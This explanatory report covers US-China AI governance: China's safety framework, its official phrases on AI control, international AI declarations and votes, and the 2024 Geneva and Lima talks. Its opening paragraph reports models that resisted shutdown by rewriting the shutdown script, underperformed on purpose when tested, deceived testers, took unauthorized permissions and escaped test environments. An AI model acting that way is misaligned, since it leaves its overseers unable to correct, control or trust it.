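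It also lists ways a model could depart from the behaviour its developers expect. To complete a task, a model might obtain permissions and resources without authorization, deceive the people testing it, hide what it can do or refuse a user's instructions. The committee supports this with cases reported in the industry. Some models kept working after an order to shut down, by rewriting or disabling the shutdown script. Others performed worse on purpose when they detected a test, and some broke out of their test environments and into real systems. Western researchers who worry about loss of control rely on much the same cases.

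The framework is guidance, not law. Wen Yuheng, who teaches at the China University of Political Science and Law, explained in CCTV News' *新闻1+1丨人工智能安全治理，再升级！* (2026) that regulators can still use it as a standard when they supervise companies. The framework puts the main responsibility on developers, who should build safety into every stage from design to withdrawal. Wang Zhiwei, of a technical centre under the Cyberspace Administration, acknowledged in CCTV News' *《人工智能安全治理框架》3.0重点关注这些方面* (2026) that China still lacks regular professional tests of models' safety guardrails.

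### What the recurring phrases mean

Chinese officials use a small set of phrases about AI, some of which have more than one meaning, and those about control are the least clear. "Controllable" (*kekong*) has been common in Chinese AI policy for years, and DigiChina quotes Arcesati as saying it can refer to political control, cybersecurity or a preference for Chinese technology over foreign. "Loss of control" (*shikong*) is narrower and probably refers to AI systems that misbehave. An essay in the party's main theory journal, published the day before Xi's speech, used a broader idea of human control that includes preserving people's own judgement and power. A Chinese official who says AI must stay under human control might therefore mean that a person must be able to switch it off, that people should go on thinking for themselves, or that the state must be able to supervise it.

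The phrase about the UN concerns who makes the rules. Each country has one vote in the General Assembly, so China can gather support from developing countries, which are a majority there. This is also why Chinese officials so often link the UN to equal access. For a government with no frontier developer of its own, the right to "develop and use AI" means chips, data centres, training and models that it can afford. China can supply much of this, and its companies would gain customers. Johanna Costigan, an editor at DigiChina, thinks the offer probably matters more to such countries than officials in Washington assume, but she doubts that Beijing would put its promises of diversity and equality ahead of its political preferences. For example, Taiwan is building a language model to depend less on Chinese ones, and Beijing seems very unlikely to support that.

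When Chinese officials oppose technology blocs, they mainly mean American export controls and similar controls by American allies. In 2023 they objected to "exclusive groups", and in 2026 Xi objected to "overstretching the national security concept" and to placing one country's security above that of others. TC260 treats export controls as a safety risk. Its framework lists, among the dangers to the AI supply chain, unnamed countries that use monopolies and export controls to cut off chips, software and services. An American negotiator who agreed to discuss "AI safety risks" as the framework defines them would therefore be agreeing to discuss chip controls.

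Wang Yi met two American visitors, John Thornton of the Asia Society and the columnist Thomas Friedman, on 23 October 2026, a month after Xi's visit to Washington. At the meeting in Xiongan, a new city near Beijing, Wang said that China and the United States had both the ability and the responsibility to develop and govern AI well together. He said they should keep it under human control and "jointly discuss globally applicable rules and standards", according to Xinhua's *China's top diplomat calls for China-U.S. joint efforts on AI development, governance* (2026). He added that they should cooperate as well as guard against risks.

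Wang's proposal gives the two countries a larger role than the UN texts do with their one-country-one-vote language. The foreign ministry made a similar point in May, when it said that two major AI powers needed to work together on AI. Smaller countries might wonder how many of the globally applicable rules would still be open to negotiation by the time they joined. The United States has a different reason to hesitate, because Trump and Kratsios have rejected global governance outright. They could accept talks with China much more easily than the global rules Wang wants those talks to produce.

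The ministry returned to the theme of blocs on 16 November, when its spokesperson Mao Ning described AI as a shared resource for humanity and opposed political or ideological divisions in developing and governing it. She was speaking at a regular briefing, according to EconoTimes' *China Rejects Political Divisions in AI, Says U.S. Summit Talks Continue*, which cited the Turkish news agency Anadolu. The two governments were discussing another meeting between Xi and Trump at the time. Mao's remarks contain no new proposal, and Anadolu's account of them does not mention human control or loss of control.

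### Whether Chinese officials say "superintelligence"

The Chinese term for superintelligence, *chaoji zhineng* (超级智能), is largely absent from China's main official texts on AI. The 2023 Initiative, the 2025 plan and Xi's 2026 speech do not use it or its English equivalent. TC260 does not use it in the framework's preface, its principles or its account of how models can misbehave. The foreign ministry also avoided it when a reporter asked about Trump's new name for AI.

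Chinese officials describe parts of the idea of superintelligence in other words. Xi's phrase "thinking machines" is figurative and could apply to today's chatbots. The committee's passage on recursive self-improvement is much closer to what researchers worry about, because it raises the possibility that AI will advance beyond human control. But the passage describes a trend, while researchers use "superintelligence" to mean a level of ability, and a government can be concerned about the trend without accepting that any system will reach that level.

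Chinese academics use the word "superintelligence" (*chaoji zhineng*) freely. Fudan University timed a report for the 2026 conference titled *超级智能时代的风险转变与伦理应对* ("Changing risks and ethical responses in the age of superintelligence"). Yi Zeng, who directs an AI ethics centre at the Chinese Academy of Sciences, spoke to the UN Security Council as an invited expert in July 2023 and said that people had not given superintelligence "any practical reasons why they should protect humankind". China's ambassador, Zhang Jun, did not use the word in the remarks that MIRI's *Promising Signals on AI Governance from China* (2026) quotes from the same session, but he warned that AI could become a "runaway wild horse" and wanted people to be able to press the stop button at critical moments.

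China therefore has official language for losing control of AI, but no established official term for superintelligence, the kind of system researchers fear most. A joint text that mentions loss of control would fit language Xi has already used, but mentioning superintelligence would require China to adopt a new term. Trump has made that term harder to agree on by using "super intelligence" to refer to all AI.

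### Rules and promotion at home

China regulates AI services at home more closely than the United States does. Public chatbots have needed security assessments and registration since 2023, and providers must also label AI-generated content. Interim rules on services that imitate human companionship took effect in mid-July 2026, according to the trade bulletin *网信产业动态周报* (2026). In *How China Views AI Risks and What to do About Them*, Matt Sheehan and Scott Singer (2025) of the Carnegie Endowment, an American think tank, found that the core purpose of China's binding AI rules had until then been to control politically sensitive content, with privacy, discrimination and jobs as secondary concerns.

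China's rules on what AI models can do are at an earlier stage than its rules on the content they produce. In July 2026 the standards authorities started work on a compulsory national standard for the security of AI agents, which carry out tasks on their own. On 31 July a spokesperson for the National Development and Reform Commission, China's economic planning agency, promised to speed up work on a general AI law, according to a later issue of the bulletin. Lu judged that summer that China still emphasized the safety of applications and placed only modest requirements on the underlying models.

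At the same time, the government promotes AI almost everywhere. In August 2025 the State Council, China's cabinet, issued its "AI Plus" policy to spread the technology throughout society, according to a January 2026 report by the China Academy of Information and Communications Technology, a state research institute. The planning agency's spokesperson said that people around the world had downloaded Chinese models more than 10 billion times. During the Shanghai conference the Chinese company Moonshot AI announced Kimi K3, a model with 2.8 trillion parameters, and soon made it available for anyone to download.

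Open-weight models are hard to reconcile with the promise of human control. A company cannot recall copies of a model's weights once it has released them, so Zhang Jun's stop button would work only on computers the company runs. TC260 acknowledges that users can remove or weaken an open model's safety mechanisms and that the developer cannot repair every copy. Yet China relies on open models to keep its promise of equal access, and they bring its companies users abroad. Schaefer took Xi's speech as a sign that Beijing was not ready to give up open models, but expected more testing before release and stricter rules on what companies may publish.

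### The dispute over sincerity

Sceptics accuse Beijing of using safety language for show and, separately, of using it to get American controls loosened. Good evidence supports the first accusation. China's binding rules are mostly about content. Its most detailed text on loss of control is not binding, and even there the committee calls promoting innovation the "first priority". Sheehan and Singer judged in October 2025 that Beijing weighed the opportunities of AI more heavily than the risks, "in both rhetoric and practice", and that its talk of safety had until then been mostly symbolic. They added that the growing technical detail might be starting to change this.

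China also has an obvious reason to talk about safety more than it used to. Lu argues that when Chinese models were far behind, officials could treat the dangers of frontier AI as distant. Now that the models are close to the best, leaders benefit from showing foreign governments and customers that China shares their concerns. Lu leaves open whether the change is "strategic or opportunistic". It could also be a sensible reaction, since a country with near-frontier models has more to fear from them.

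The sceptics can quote the official texts on export controls. The 2023 Initiative contains both the promise of human control and the attack on coercive trade measures. In Xi's speech, the sentence on keeping AI under human control comes just before the one on overstretching national security. After the Beijing summit in May, Fudan University's *Xi-Trump Meeting Recalibrates China–U.S. AI Competition and Cooperation* (2026) called chips the "most practically consequential and readily verifiable test" of both sides' sincerity in the AI dialogue. If negotiators accepted that test, Washington would have to sell chips to show good faith, while Beijing could pass without changing how it supervises AI models.

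This is strong evidence that Beijing wants the controls loosened and will raise them whenever AI is on the agenda. It is weaker evidence that the fear is invented, because a government can want chips and also worry about what its own companies will build with them. If the safety language were only a bargaining tool, it should appear mainly in texts for foreigners. Sheehan and Singer found that the 2025 edition of the safety framework was meant mainly for Chinese ministries, standards bodies and companies. TC260 released it during a domestic cybersecurity week rather than at the UN General Assembly a week later, and within ten days invited organizations to help draft a formal standard for grading AI risks. The 2026 edition came out at the same annual event, so the September summit does not explain its timing. However, the committee published an English translation of that edition alongside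 the Chinese text.

The experts who advise the government provide further evidence that the concern is real. In February 2025 China founded the China AI Safety and Development Association, its counterpart to other countries' AI safety institutes. Its leaders include Zeng, the policy scholar Xue Lan and Andrew Yao, a winner of the Turing Award, computing's highest prize. Yao warned that year that sufficiently intelligent models "will deceive people". At a meeting in London in April 2026, Yao and Zhang Yaqin of Tsinghua University joined Western scientists in a statement warning that AI could give groups with little technical skill some of the hacking abilities of states within a year.

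Some such arguments have now reached official channels, although scientists do not set policy and some of these scientists held similar views long before the government took up the subject. After the 2025 framework came out, the Cyberspace Administration's website published a commentary by Wang Yingchun of the Shanghai Artificial Intelligence Laboratory, who wrote that the framework was meant to protect national security, social stability and the long-term survival of humanity, according to China Daily.

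The case for taking China's leaders at their word relies mostly on quotations. MIRI, an American group that campaigns for an international halt to the development of superintelligence, has collected them in a memo, including Vice Premier Ding Xuexiang's warning in January 2025 that "reckless competition among countries" over AI could lead to an obvious danger that everyone ignores. The statements are genuine and come from senior people, but the memo is selective. It quotes Xi on keeping AI under human control and stops just before the sentence about national security. It also includes little about how much of the 2025 plan is devoted to growth. Someone who read only the memo would overestimate how much of China's AI diplomacy concerns loss of control.

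Sheehan and Singer point out that the party also has its own reason to fear such an outcome, since an AI system that escaped human control would escape the party's control too. That makes the concern more believable, but also less like a Western safety researcher's. Even after Xi's speech, Arcesati found it unclear whether China's leaders were worried about alignment, the problem of making an AI system pursue the goals its developers intend. Chinese regulators could respond to the party's fear by supervising companies and users more closely, and still do little research on why models deceive their testers.

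Concern about loss of control is probably real among China's technical experts and regulators, and since 2026 it has appeared in Xi's own speeches. How much the leadership would give up because of it is unknown. A rule requiring Chinese companies to hold back models they could not control would be much better evidence of the leadership's willingness to make sacrifices than another speech. The export controls on AI technology that Beijing proposed in October 2026 do not settle the question. In July, when the Chinese press was discussing limits on open models, Arcesati had already warned that Beijing might want such limits to prevent accidents or only to keep valuable know-how at home.

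## International AI texts the two governments signed, refused or voted on

Since 2023, other governments have repeatedly asked the United States and China to support international texts on AI. The table lists the main texts and what each government did. None of the texts legally binds a country to change how it builds or uses AI. UN General Assembly resolutions are only recommendations, but they can create new UN bodies, over which the two governments have disagreed sharply.

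| Date | Text | What it commits to | United States | China |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Feb 2023 | Call to Action, REAIM conference, The Hague | Responsible use of military AI and further discussion | Endorsed | Endorsed |
| Nov 2023 | Bletchley Declaration | Joint work on understanding the risks of frontier AI | Signed | Signed |
| Mar 2024 | UN resolution on "safe, secure and trustworthy" AI | Promoting such AI for development, with respect for human rights | Proposed it | Co-sponsored |
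| May 2024 | Seoul Ministerial Statement | Work on thresholds at which frontier AI risks become severe | Signed | Did not sign |
| Jul 2024 | UN resolution on AI capacity-building | Help for poorer countries to develop and use AI | Co-sponsored | Proposed it |
| Sep 2024 | Blueprint for Action, REAIM, Seoul | More detailed principles for military AI | Endorsed | Did not endorse |
| Nov 2024 | UN committee vote on military AI | Study of its opportunities and dangers | For | Did not oppose or abstain |
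| Feb 2025 | Paris summit statement | Open, inclusive and sustainable AI | Refused | Signed |
| Aug 2025 | UN resolution on a scientific panel and Global Dialogue | A panel of 40 experts and regular talks between governments | Joined consensus | Joined consensus |
| Dec 2025 | UN resolution on military AI | Three days of informal talks in Geneva | Against | Did not oppose or abstain |
| Feb 2026 | Pathways to Action, REAIM, A Coruña | 20 points on military AI, including human oversight | Did not endorse | Did not endorse |
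| Feb 2026 | UN vote on the scientific panel's members | Starting the panel's work | Against | For |
| Feb 2026 | New Delhi summit declaration | Voluntary cooperation on spreading AI's benefits | Signed | Signed |
| Sep 2026 | Declaration by 22 countries at the UN | Compulsory testing of frontier AI before release | Did not sign | Did not sign |

### From Bletchley to New Delhi

In November 2023 Britain held the first AI Safety Summit at Bletchley Park. The United States and China were among the 28 countries that, along with the European Union, signed a declaration accepting that the most capable models could cause "serious, even catastrophic, harm", whether deliberate or unintentional. It remains the strongest statement about frontier AI that both governments have endorsed. The signatories committed only to study the risks together and to adopt domestic policies suited to their own circumstances.

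According to the House of Lords Library, the countries that attended the summit commissioned an international report on AI safety, whose 2025 edition covered loss of control.

At a second summit in Seoul in May 2024, ministers agreed to work on thresholds above which a frontier model's risks would be severe unless its developer reduced them. The United States signed the statement, but China did not.

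The two governments cooperated more easily at the UN in 2024. In March the General Assembly adopted an American resolution without a vote, with the support of more than 120 other countries (Global Issues, *General Assembly adopts landmark resolution on artificial intelligence*, 2024). China co-sponsored it. In July the United States co-sponsored a Chinese resolution that asked richer countries to help poorer ones with training, infrastructure and access to the technology. Neither resolution covers military AI or limits what a model may do. Washington was restricting China's access to advanced chips throughout this period, but supporting each other's general principles did not require either government to give up anything in that dispute.

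France, which hosted the third summit in Paris in February 2025, moved the emphasis from safety to access, jobs and energy use. About 60 countries signed the closing statement, including China, but the United States and Britain refused. Vice President Vance gave no detailed objections to the text. In his speech at the summit, he said that excessive regulation could kill a new industry as it was taking off, and he warned other countries against technology deals with authoritarian governments. The British government said the statement was not clear enough about global governance in practice and did not deal adequately with national security.

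A year later, in New Delhi, the United States and China both signed a declaration that endorsed secure and trustworthy AI and set up voluntary projects for sharing tools and expertise. Kratsios, who led the American delegation, had told the summit that the United States totally rejected global governance of AI. Signing was compatible with that position because the declaration created no institution with authority over anyone. The American signature also makes it harder to explain the refusal in Paris as a rejection of international AI texts in general.

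### The UN's scientific panel and Global Dialogue

The United States supported the idea of a UN panel on AI before Trump returned to office. In September 2024 the General Assembly adopted the Global Digital Compact, a set of commitments on digital technology, without a vote. In it, governments promised to create an independent scientific panel and start a global dialogue on AI governance.

In August 2025 the General Assembly set the terms for the panel and the dialogue. The panel would have 40 experts to assess AI's risks, opportunities and impact, and governments would discuss policy in the dialogue. The United Nations' *General Assembly Takes Action on Drafts on Security Council Equitable Representation* records that this resolution was adopted by consensus. At the same meeting the American delegate demanded a vote on a text about cooperation with a group of former Soviet states, and cast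 the only vote against it. The Trump administration was therefore willing to object alone that day, but it did not call for a vote on the AI resolution. About four weeks later, Kratsios gave his Security Council speech against centralized control of AI.

The American position had hardened by February 2026. When the Secretary-General proposed 40 members for the panel, the United States demanded a recorded vote and lost 117 to 2. Only Paraguay voted with it, and two countries abstained. The US representative called the panel and the dialogue a "significant overreach of the UN's mandate and competence", according to the United Nations' *General Assembly Appoints Artificial Intelligence Panel*. She said the UN should return to peace, human rights and humanitarian aid and not try to "regulate or stifle" technologies that would decide economic and strategic competition. China and America's allies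 in Europe and Asia voted in favour, according to Newsday.

The American objection is stronger against the dialogue than against the panel. The panel's job is to write an annual report summarizing existing research, and it has no power to regulate. Governments could use the dialogue to build support for common rules, although it cannot impose them either.

China voted for the panel, and its delegate asked the members to treat capacity-building as a "core issue" and to reflect the needs of countries at different stages of development. If the panel followed that advice, it would spend much of its time on who gets access to AI and less on whether developers can control their most capable models. China's vote therefore does not by itself show that it is concerned about loss of control.

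The consensus on the UN's role has since weakened further. In November 2026 Russia introduced a draft on the UN's part in governing civilian AI, and the Assembly's economic committee approved it by 79 votes to 57, with 47 abstentions. The American delegation said the draft favoured particular technologies and approaches. The EU, which had welcomed the panel, also objected, because it thought the text would influence a separate UN process before talks on that process had properly started. Canada, Australia and New Zealand had mainly procedural complaints, according to EconoTimes' *UN committee approves AI governance draft after divided vote* (2026). Press accounts do not report how China voted. The full Assembly is due to consider the draft this month. Many of the 57 votes against came from supporters of the panel, so the result doesn't show how many countries support or oppose UN involvement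 in AI.

### Military AI

China, and later the United States, stopped supporting the conferences on Responsible AI in the Military Domain (REAIM), which the Netherlands and South Korea started. The United States and China both endorsed a short Call to Action in 2023. In Seoul in 2024, more than 60 countries, including the United States but not China, endorsed a more detailed Blueprint for Action. Chinese officials afterwards mentioned Xi's own governance initiative and said they remained open to cooperation, without explaining what they disliked in the text.

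Neither the United States nor China endorsed the declaration from the third REAIM conference, held in the Spanish city of A Coruña in February 2026. RSIS (2026), a school of international studies in Singapore, noted that it was the first REAIM document that neither country had endorsed. The declaration is not binding. Its 20 points include human oversight of AI-enabled weapons, clear chains of command, risk assessments and training, according to Capacity's *US and China snub military AI agreement at global summit* (2026). At first, 35 of the 85 countries present signed. Spain's Ministry of Foreign Affairs' *A Coruña Declaration* (2026) now lists 45.

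Neither government has publicly explained its decision in much detail. Geopolitechs' *U.S. and China Decline to Join Military AI Responsibility Declaration* quotes China's delegate as promising to deepen practical cooperation and contribute to the governance of military AI. Jin Liang of the Beijing Daily attributed the American absence to a strategic unwillingness to accept binding rules, but that explanation doesn't fit a voluntary declaration, and China had not signed it either. Dawn's *US, China opt out of joint declaration on AI use in military* (2026) reports that some delegates told Reuters that tension between Washington and its European allies had made countries hesitant to sign joint agreements. This could help explain why fewer allies signed, but not why China did not.

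In November 2024 the UN disarmament committee approved a draft resolution on the security implications of military AI by 165 votes to 2, with North Korea and Russia opposed, according to the United Nations' *Fourteen New Drafts, Including on Implications of Artificial Intelligence in Military Domain*. The United States voted for that draft but against a similar one a year later. The American delegation said the new text risked starting down an "unwelcome and unhelpful path" towards global governance, according to the Arms Control Association's *U.S., Russia Oppose UN Resolutions on Military Use of AI*.

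The second text added a three-day meeting for governments to exchange views, so the Trump administration could say it was objecting to a new process. But the meeting was informal and could not adopt rules. *UN Members Discuss AI in the Military Domain* (Klare, 2026) reported that the meeting took place in Geneva in June 2026 and was the first of its kind under UN auspices.

On the same day in December 2025, the Assembly adopted a resolution on AI in nuclear command systems by 118 votes to 9. It demanded that people keep control and oversight of the systems that command nuclear weapons and carry orders to them. The United States, Russia, Britain and France voted against it. The United Nations' *General Assembly Adopts More Than 60 Resolutions, Decisions of Its First Committee* does not list China among the nine, so China was the only one of the five recognized nuclear powers that did not vote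 against it. A year earlier, Xi and Joe Biden had jointly said that people should control the decision to use nuclear weapons. The resolution went further by covering whole command and communications systems.

China was more cautious about autonomous weapons, which can select and attack targets without a person approving each strike. It abstained on a resolution supporting further work towards an international instrument, while the United States voted against it. Talks in November 2026 ended with an agreement to hold more talks. CNA's *Nations at UN talks on AI killer robots agree to more talks* (2026) reported that opposition from large arms producers, including the United States and Russia, had weakened the outcome and left open whether future measures would be legally binding.

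### What each government accepts

The United States and China have both supported broad, voluntary texts on civilian AI, such as the Bletchley Declaration, the two UN resolutions of 2024 and the New Delhi declaration. They are less likely to agree when a text deals with weapons, creates a continuing process or sets out specific actions for frontier developers.

The United States supported all seven texts in the table from before Trump's return in 2025, and has refused or opposed five of the seven texts since. The texts also changed, so these totals overstate the effect of the change of president. The votes on military AI are better evidence of that effect, because the subject stayed the same and the American vote reversed. The vote on the panel is also better evidence, because the United States had agreed to the panel in principle in 2024. The change was not immediate or complete, since the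 administration let the panel's founding resolution pass in August 2025 and signed in New Delhi six months later.

China's conduct has changed less. It stayed out of two of the first seven texts and two of the last seven. Smaller groups of countries drafted all four, rather than the whole General Assembly, which fits Beijing's preference for the UN. But China signed at Bletchley and in Paris, where Western governments were the hosts, so the forum can't fully explain its refusals. The texts it refused also dealt with military practice, thresholds for dangerous models or compulsory testing. Chinese officials may have objected to the content as much as to the groups that drafted it, and their public statements don't make clear which mattered more.

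Neither government has accepted a binding international limit on frontier models, though each has signed a treaty about AI. In September 2024 the United States signed the Council of Europe's convention on AI, human rights, democracy and the rule of law. The Senate has not consented to the convention, which does not limit models' capabilities. China signed the WAICO agreement, whose published aims do not include limiting capabilities either.

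Neither government has yet received a finished treaty that would limit frontier models. The nearest thing to one came in September 2026, when Finland and Norway led 22 countries in declaring that AI must stay under human direction, oversight and control. They called for mandatory testing before release and suggested an oversight body like the International Atomic Energy Agency, which inspects civilian nuclear sites. The United States, China and Britain all declined to sign, according to Mills (2026), in *UN AI Vote Splits 79-57 as China Backs UN Rules*. China had already endorsed the principle of human control many times, so it seems more likely to have objected to the demands attached to that principle or to the group making them.

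### Britain's proposed Manchester Compact

Andy Burnham, the British prime minister, hopes to bring both governments into an AI agreement through the G20, which Britain will chair in 2027. He presented Britain as an "honest broker" when he announced the idea in September, according to Stanciuc's *Andy Burnham seeks global AI deal via UK G20 presidency* (2026). The summit will take place in Manchester on 27 and 28 November 2027. Burnham has conceded that it will not be easy to find terms acceptable to both powers, according to *媒体：2027年G20峰会主题将是制定人工智能全球标准* (2026), a summary by the Russian state agency Sputnik of a report in The Economist.

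On 30 November 2026, he told a committee of MPs what the compact would cover and read them a letter from the AI Security Institute, the British government body that tests frontier models. The institute had warned that companies were using AI to build their next models and that this seemed to be speeding up development. It called the possibility of AI building better AI without human involvement "highly uncertain", according to the transcript in Byrne (2026), *Today's AI debate with Andy Burnham*.

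The Prime Minister's Office's *We need to draw a line in the sand* (2026) lists four "guardrails" for the compact:

- AI does what people want, and they can tell when it is going wrong and step in.
- Developers are open about the risks they know of and report incidents quickly, so that governments and the public are informed.
- Independent experts can check how developers manage those risks.
- AI serves purposes such as science and medicine, and stays out of the hands of people who would misuse it.

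These points set no limit on how capable a model may be and no penalty for breaking them. They are more specific than the Bletchley Declaration, especially on incident reports and outside checks. The AI Security Institute is due to publish details of proposed international standards before the G20 leaders meet in Miami this month.

Neither Washington nor Beijing had published an official response by 6 December, but their existing policies suggest where each might object. The Trump administration has already persuaded leading companies to accept external auditors, which is close to the third guardrail, but it did so through a voluntary American accord and could reject the same practice in a global text. Chinese officials could endorse the first guardrail in words Xi has already used. They would find independent checks harder to accept if "independent" meant foreign experts, or anyone the state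 did not supervise. China's commitment to open-weight models could also make the fourth guardrail hard for Beijing to accept.

Because G20 leaders normally adopt declarations by consensus, either government could also hold out for weaker wording. In Johannesburg in November 2025, however, the leaders issued a declaration despite an American boycott. A Manchester text without the United States would leave out the country whose companies build the strongest models. Chatham House's *How the UK should push for safer AI* (2026) argues that Britain needs both the United States and China on board. The Greek news site Enikos, summarizing a Politico report in *«Συμμαχία των Προθύμων» για το AI* (2026), nevertheless described the plan as a "coalition of the willing", which usually means going ahead with whoever agrees.

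Britain's record may complicate its role as a broker. Like the United States, it refused to sign the Paris statement, and it did not sign the September declaration on human control. Burnham has also put international agreement ahead of a dedicated British AI law, despite pressure from Parliament, according to Business Quarter's *Britain prioritises international agreement on AI regulation* (2026). That leaves him free to adjust the terms for Washington and Beijing, but he will be asking them to accept safeguards that Britain has not yet written into a dedicated law.

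## Woodside, Geneva and Lima: the talks of 2023 and 2024

Two weeks after both governments signed the Bletchley Declaration, Biden and Xi met in Woodside, California, and agreed that their officials would talk directly about AI. The White House's *Readout of President Joe Biden's Meeting with President Xi Jinping* (2023) had one sentence on AI, which said the talks were meant to reduce the dangers of advanced AI and make it safer. Xinhua's *Xi, Biden agree to establish China-U.S. gov't talks on AI* (2023) confirmed the agreement the same day. Neither government named the officials, the date or the agenda. Analysts at the Carnegie Endowment (2023) called the result a "modest deliverable" and found the Chinese statement vaguer than the American one because it listed AI as one of several subjects for cooperation, alongside others such as counternarcotics.

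Jake Sullivan, Biden's national security adviser, believed Xi and Wang Yi were sincere. He told the Los Angeles Times, for *Fears of an AI breakthrough force the U.S. and China to talk* (2026), that in private both men seemed to accept that the technology required some cooperation. But he thought they felt much less urgency than the Americans and expected a long process.

### One day in Geneva

It took six months to arrange a meeting. Antony Blinken, the US secretary of state, and Wang agreed in Beijing in April 2024 to hold a first session. Shortly before the session, American officials told reporters that they wanted to exchange views on the technical risks of advanced systems and expected no concrete results, according to Nextgov's *US, China to meet on AI risks* (2024). They ruled out joint research. Beijing most wanted to raise the export controls on chips. The American officials said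 that their country's technology protection policies, which included those controls, were "not up for negotiation", according to Martina and Hunnicutt's *US, China meet in Geneva to discuss AI risks*.

On 14 May about nine officials from each side talked for seven hours in a Geneva hotel, according to The Japan Times (2024). Tarun Chhabra of the White House National Security Council and Seth Center, the State Department's acting envoy for emerging technology, led the American team. Yang Tao, head of the foreign ministry's department for North America and Oceania, led the Chinese team.

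The two governments issued no joint statement. The table compares the White House's account, *Statement from NSC Spokesperson Adrienne Watson on the U.S.-PRC Talks* (2024), with the Chinese foreign ministry's, which the newsletter Geopolitechs translated.

| Subject | American readout | Chinese readout |
|---|---|---|
| Tone | Candid and constructive | In-depth, professional and constructive |
| Risk | AI must be safe, secure and trustworthy to bring its benefits | AI brings both opportunities and risks |
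| Complaint | Misuse of AI, "including by the PRC" | American restrictions and pressure on Chinese AI |
| Global rules | Keep building a global consensus | The UN should lead in forming widely accepted standards |
| Next steps | Keep lines of communication open | Carry out what the two presidents agreed |

*In first AI dialogue, U.S. cites ‘misuse’ of AI by China* (Keaten and Chan, 2024) noted that Watson did not explain what misuse the Americans had in mind. Neither readout mentions loss of control or nuclear weapons, although The Japan Times reported that both delegations had stressed a shared wish to prevent a nuclear war started by a computer.

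### Who came, and what they wanted to discuss

American accounts of the session became harsher with time. Four people who attended told the Los Angeles Times in 2026 that the US delegation had arrived with high hopes, but that the Chinese officials dismissed its concerns about runaway AI as academic and quickly turned to export controls. In *Trump and Xi Should Tackle a Previously Impossible AI Conversation*, Singer (2026) wrote that the United States had brought technical experts to discuss extreme risks in detail, while China had brought foreign policy experts who wanted the export controls lifted. Brookings' *How the US and China can cooperate to reduce urgent AI risks* called the meeting "a mismatch" for much the same reason.

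R Street Institute's *AI Dialogue with China* goes further, claiming that Beijing sent non-technical staff from the foreign ministry. But the White House's list of participants also includes China's science and industry ministries, its economic planning agency and the Cyberspace Administration, though these bodies may have sent administrators instead of engineers. Soon after the meeting, Geopolitechs pointed out that Beijing had put the foreign ministry's department for relations with America in charge, although the ministry's arms control department usually handles global AI negotiations. Geopolitechs inferred that China saw the session mainly as part of its relationship with America and treated AI safety as secondary.

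According to both readouts, the two sides presented their views on risk, so the Chinese delegation did discuss safety to some extent. The American participants complained that their counterparts did not take the most extreme risks seriously and moved on to chips.

No Chinese participant appears to have given a public account of the day beyond the ministry's readout. The Geopolitechs commentary, whose author had joined several expert discussions on AI governance in China and abroad, gives some idea of how the meeting looked from Beijing. It called Geneva a "dialogue for the sake of dialogue" and considered it a success that the two sides had sat down calmly at all. It reported that most Chinese experts cared more about China's right to develop AI than about existential risk. Some thought China already regulated AI more strictly than the United States, where Congress had passed no AI law and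 the government relied on companies' promises and an executive order that might not survive the election. Trump revoked the order eight months later.

China-US Focus' *China and the United States Begin Official AI Dialogue* (2024) adds that the Chinese side proposed joint research projects, which Washington had already ruled out. Chinese officials could easily have seen the American position as one-sided, with Washington asking to discuss restraint but unwilling to discuss its own restrictions on China. Sun Chenghao of Tsinghua University, who has taken part in unofficial (track-two) expert talks, said in 2026 that China probably hoped Washington would distinguish between "AI governance and technological containment", according to Republic World's *Trump–Xi Summit Puts AI Rivalry in Spotlight Amid Mythos Model Shockwaves*.

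Former American officials disagree about why the Chinese delegation treated loss of control so lightly. Sullivan thinks the indifference was mostly genuine. In his view, Chinese leaders were less convinced than Americans that companies would soon build artificial general intelligence (AGI), meaning AI that can do any intellectual task a person can, so its dangers seemed abstract to them. Daniel Remler, who led AI policy at the State Department and was in Geneva, doubts that China was uninterested in AGI or unaware of its risks.

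China's record supports Remler's view that Chinese officials were aware of AI's dangers. China's ambassador had warned the Security Council about AI becoming a "runaway wild horse" ten months earlier, and its government had signed the Bletchley text on catastrophic harm. But officials can know about a danger without thinking it urgent. They also had a reason to distrust American warnings. Sullivan said the Chinese naturally suspect "a trap" in any American proposal to limit a capability, and a limit on frontier models can look like a way to keep China in second place in that field.

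### The Lima sentence

Biden and Xi met for the last time as presidents on 16 November 2024 in Lima, Peru, eleven days after Trump won the American election. According to the White House's *Readout of President Joe Biden's Meeting with President Xi Jinping* (2024), they affirmed "the need to maintain human control over the decision to use nuclear weapons". Sullivan told reporters that the two countries had never made this statement before.

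The two governments' accounts matched much more closely after Lima than after Geneva. The Chinese Foreign Ministry's readout, *President Xi Jinping Meets with U.S. President Joe Biden in Lima* (2024), uses the same words about nuclear weapons as the American account. It omits the American lines about AI risk and developing military AI prudently, but the ministry's spokesperson included both a few hours later in *An Overview of the Meeting Between Chinese and US Presidents in Lima* (2024). Both governments issued summaries, but the presidents did not sign a document.

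Both governments placed the sentence in a passage on AI, though it does not mention AI. It covers only the decision to use nuclear weapons, and on any ordinary reading it means that no machine should make that decision alone. The Los Angeles Times later wrote that the two sides had agreed to keep AI out of the "command and control" of nuclear weapons, which is a much broader promise. Command and control also includes the sensors that detect an attack, the software that helps plan a response and the networks that carry orders. Under the Lima wording, AI could interpret radar data, choose targets and recommend a strike, as long as a person gave the final order.

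These omissions matter because a leader's decision depends on the information behind it. In 1983 a Soviet early-warning system reported American missiles that did not exist, and the duty officer, Stanislav Petrov, correctly judged it a false alarm. If an AI system had filtered the data and presented a confident summary, a person in Petrov's position might have had less reason to doubt the warning. Biden and Xi did not define "human control", so an official who approved a machine's recommendation within seconds could arguably satisfy the sentence.

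The nuclear commitment also does not cover other weapons. A drone that attacked the wrong ship, or an AI-assisted cyberattack on a power grid, could start a crisis between nuclear powers, but the leaders made only a general statement about prudence in military AI. The two governments made a wider military statement in 2026.

The Lima statement includes no means of verification. Neither government agreed to describe its systems, admit inspectors or hold a meeting to review compliance. Such checks would be hard to design because the software in nuclear command systems is among the most secret that any state owns.

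Verification matters less here than it would for a limit on frontier models, because a leader gains little by giving up the decision to start a nuclear war. The main exception is retaliation. A government that fears losing its leaders in a first strike might want a system that can respond without them. The Soviet Union built one in the 1980s, called Perimeter, which could send launch orders after an attack had killed the leadership. China might want such a system more than the United States does because it has far fewer weapons.

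### Why Lima was possible

The sentence required very little of either government. The United States had already pledged in 2022 to keep a human involved in any use of nuclear weapons. Keaten (2024) reported in *Top US and Chinese officials begin talks on AI in Geneva* that Paul Scharre of the think tank CNAS called strict human control "a low bar to clear" for an agreement on military AI. Sullivan said in Lima that he saw no imminent risk of anyone handing nuclear weapons over to AI.

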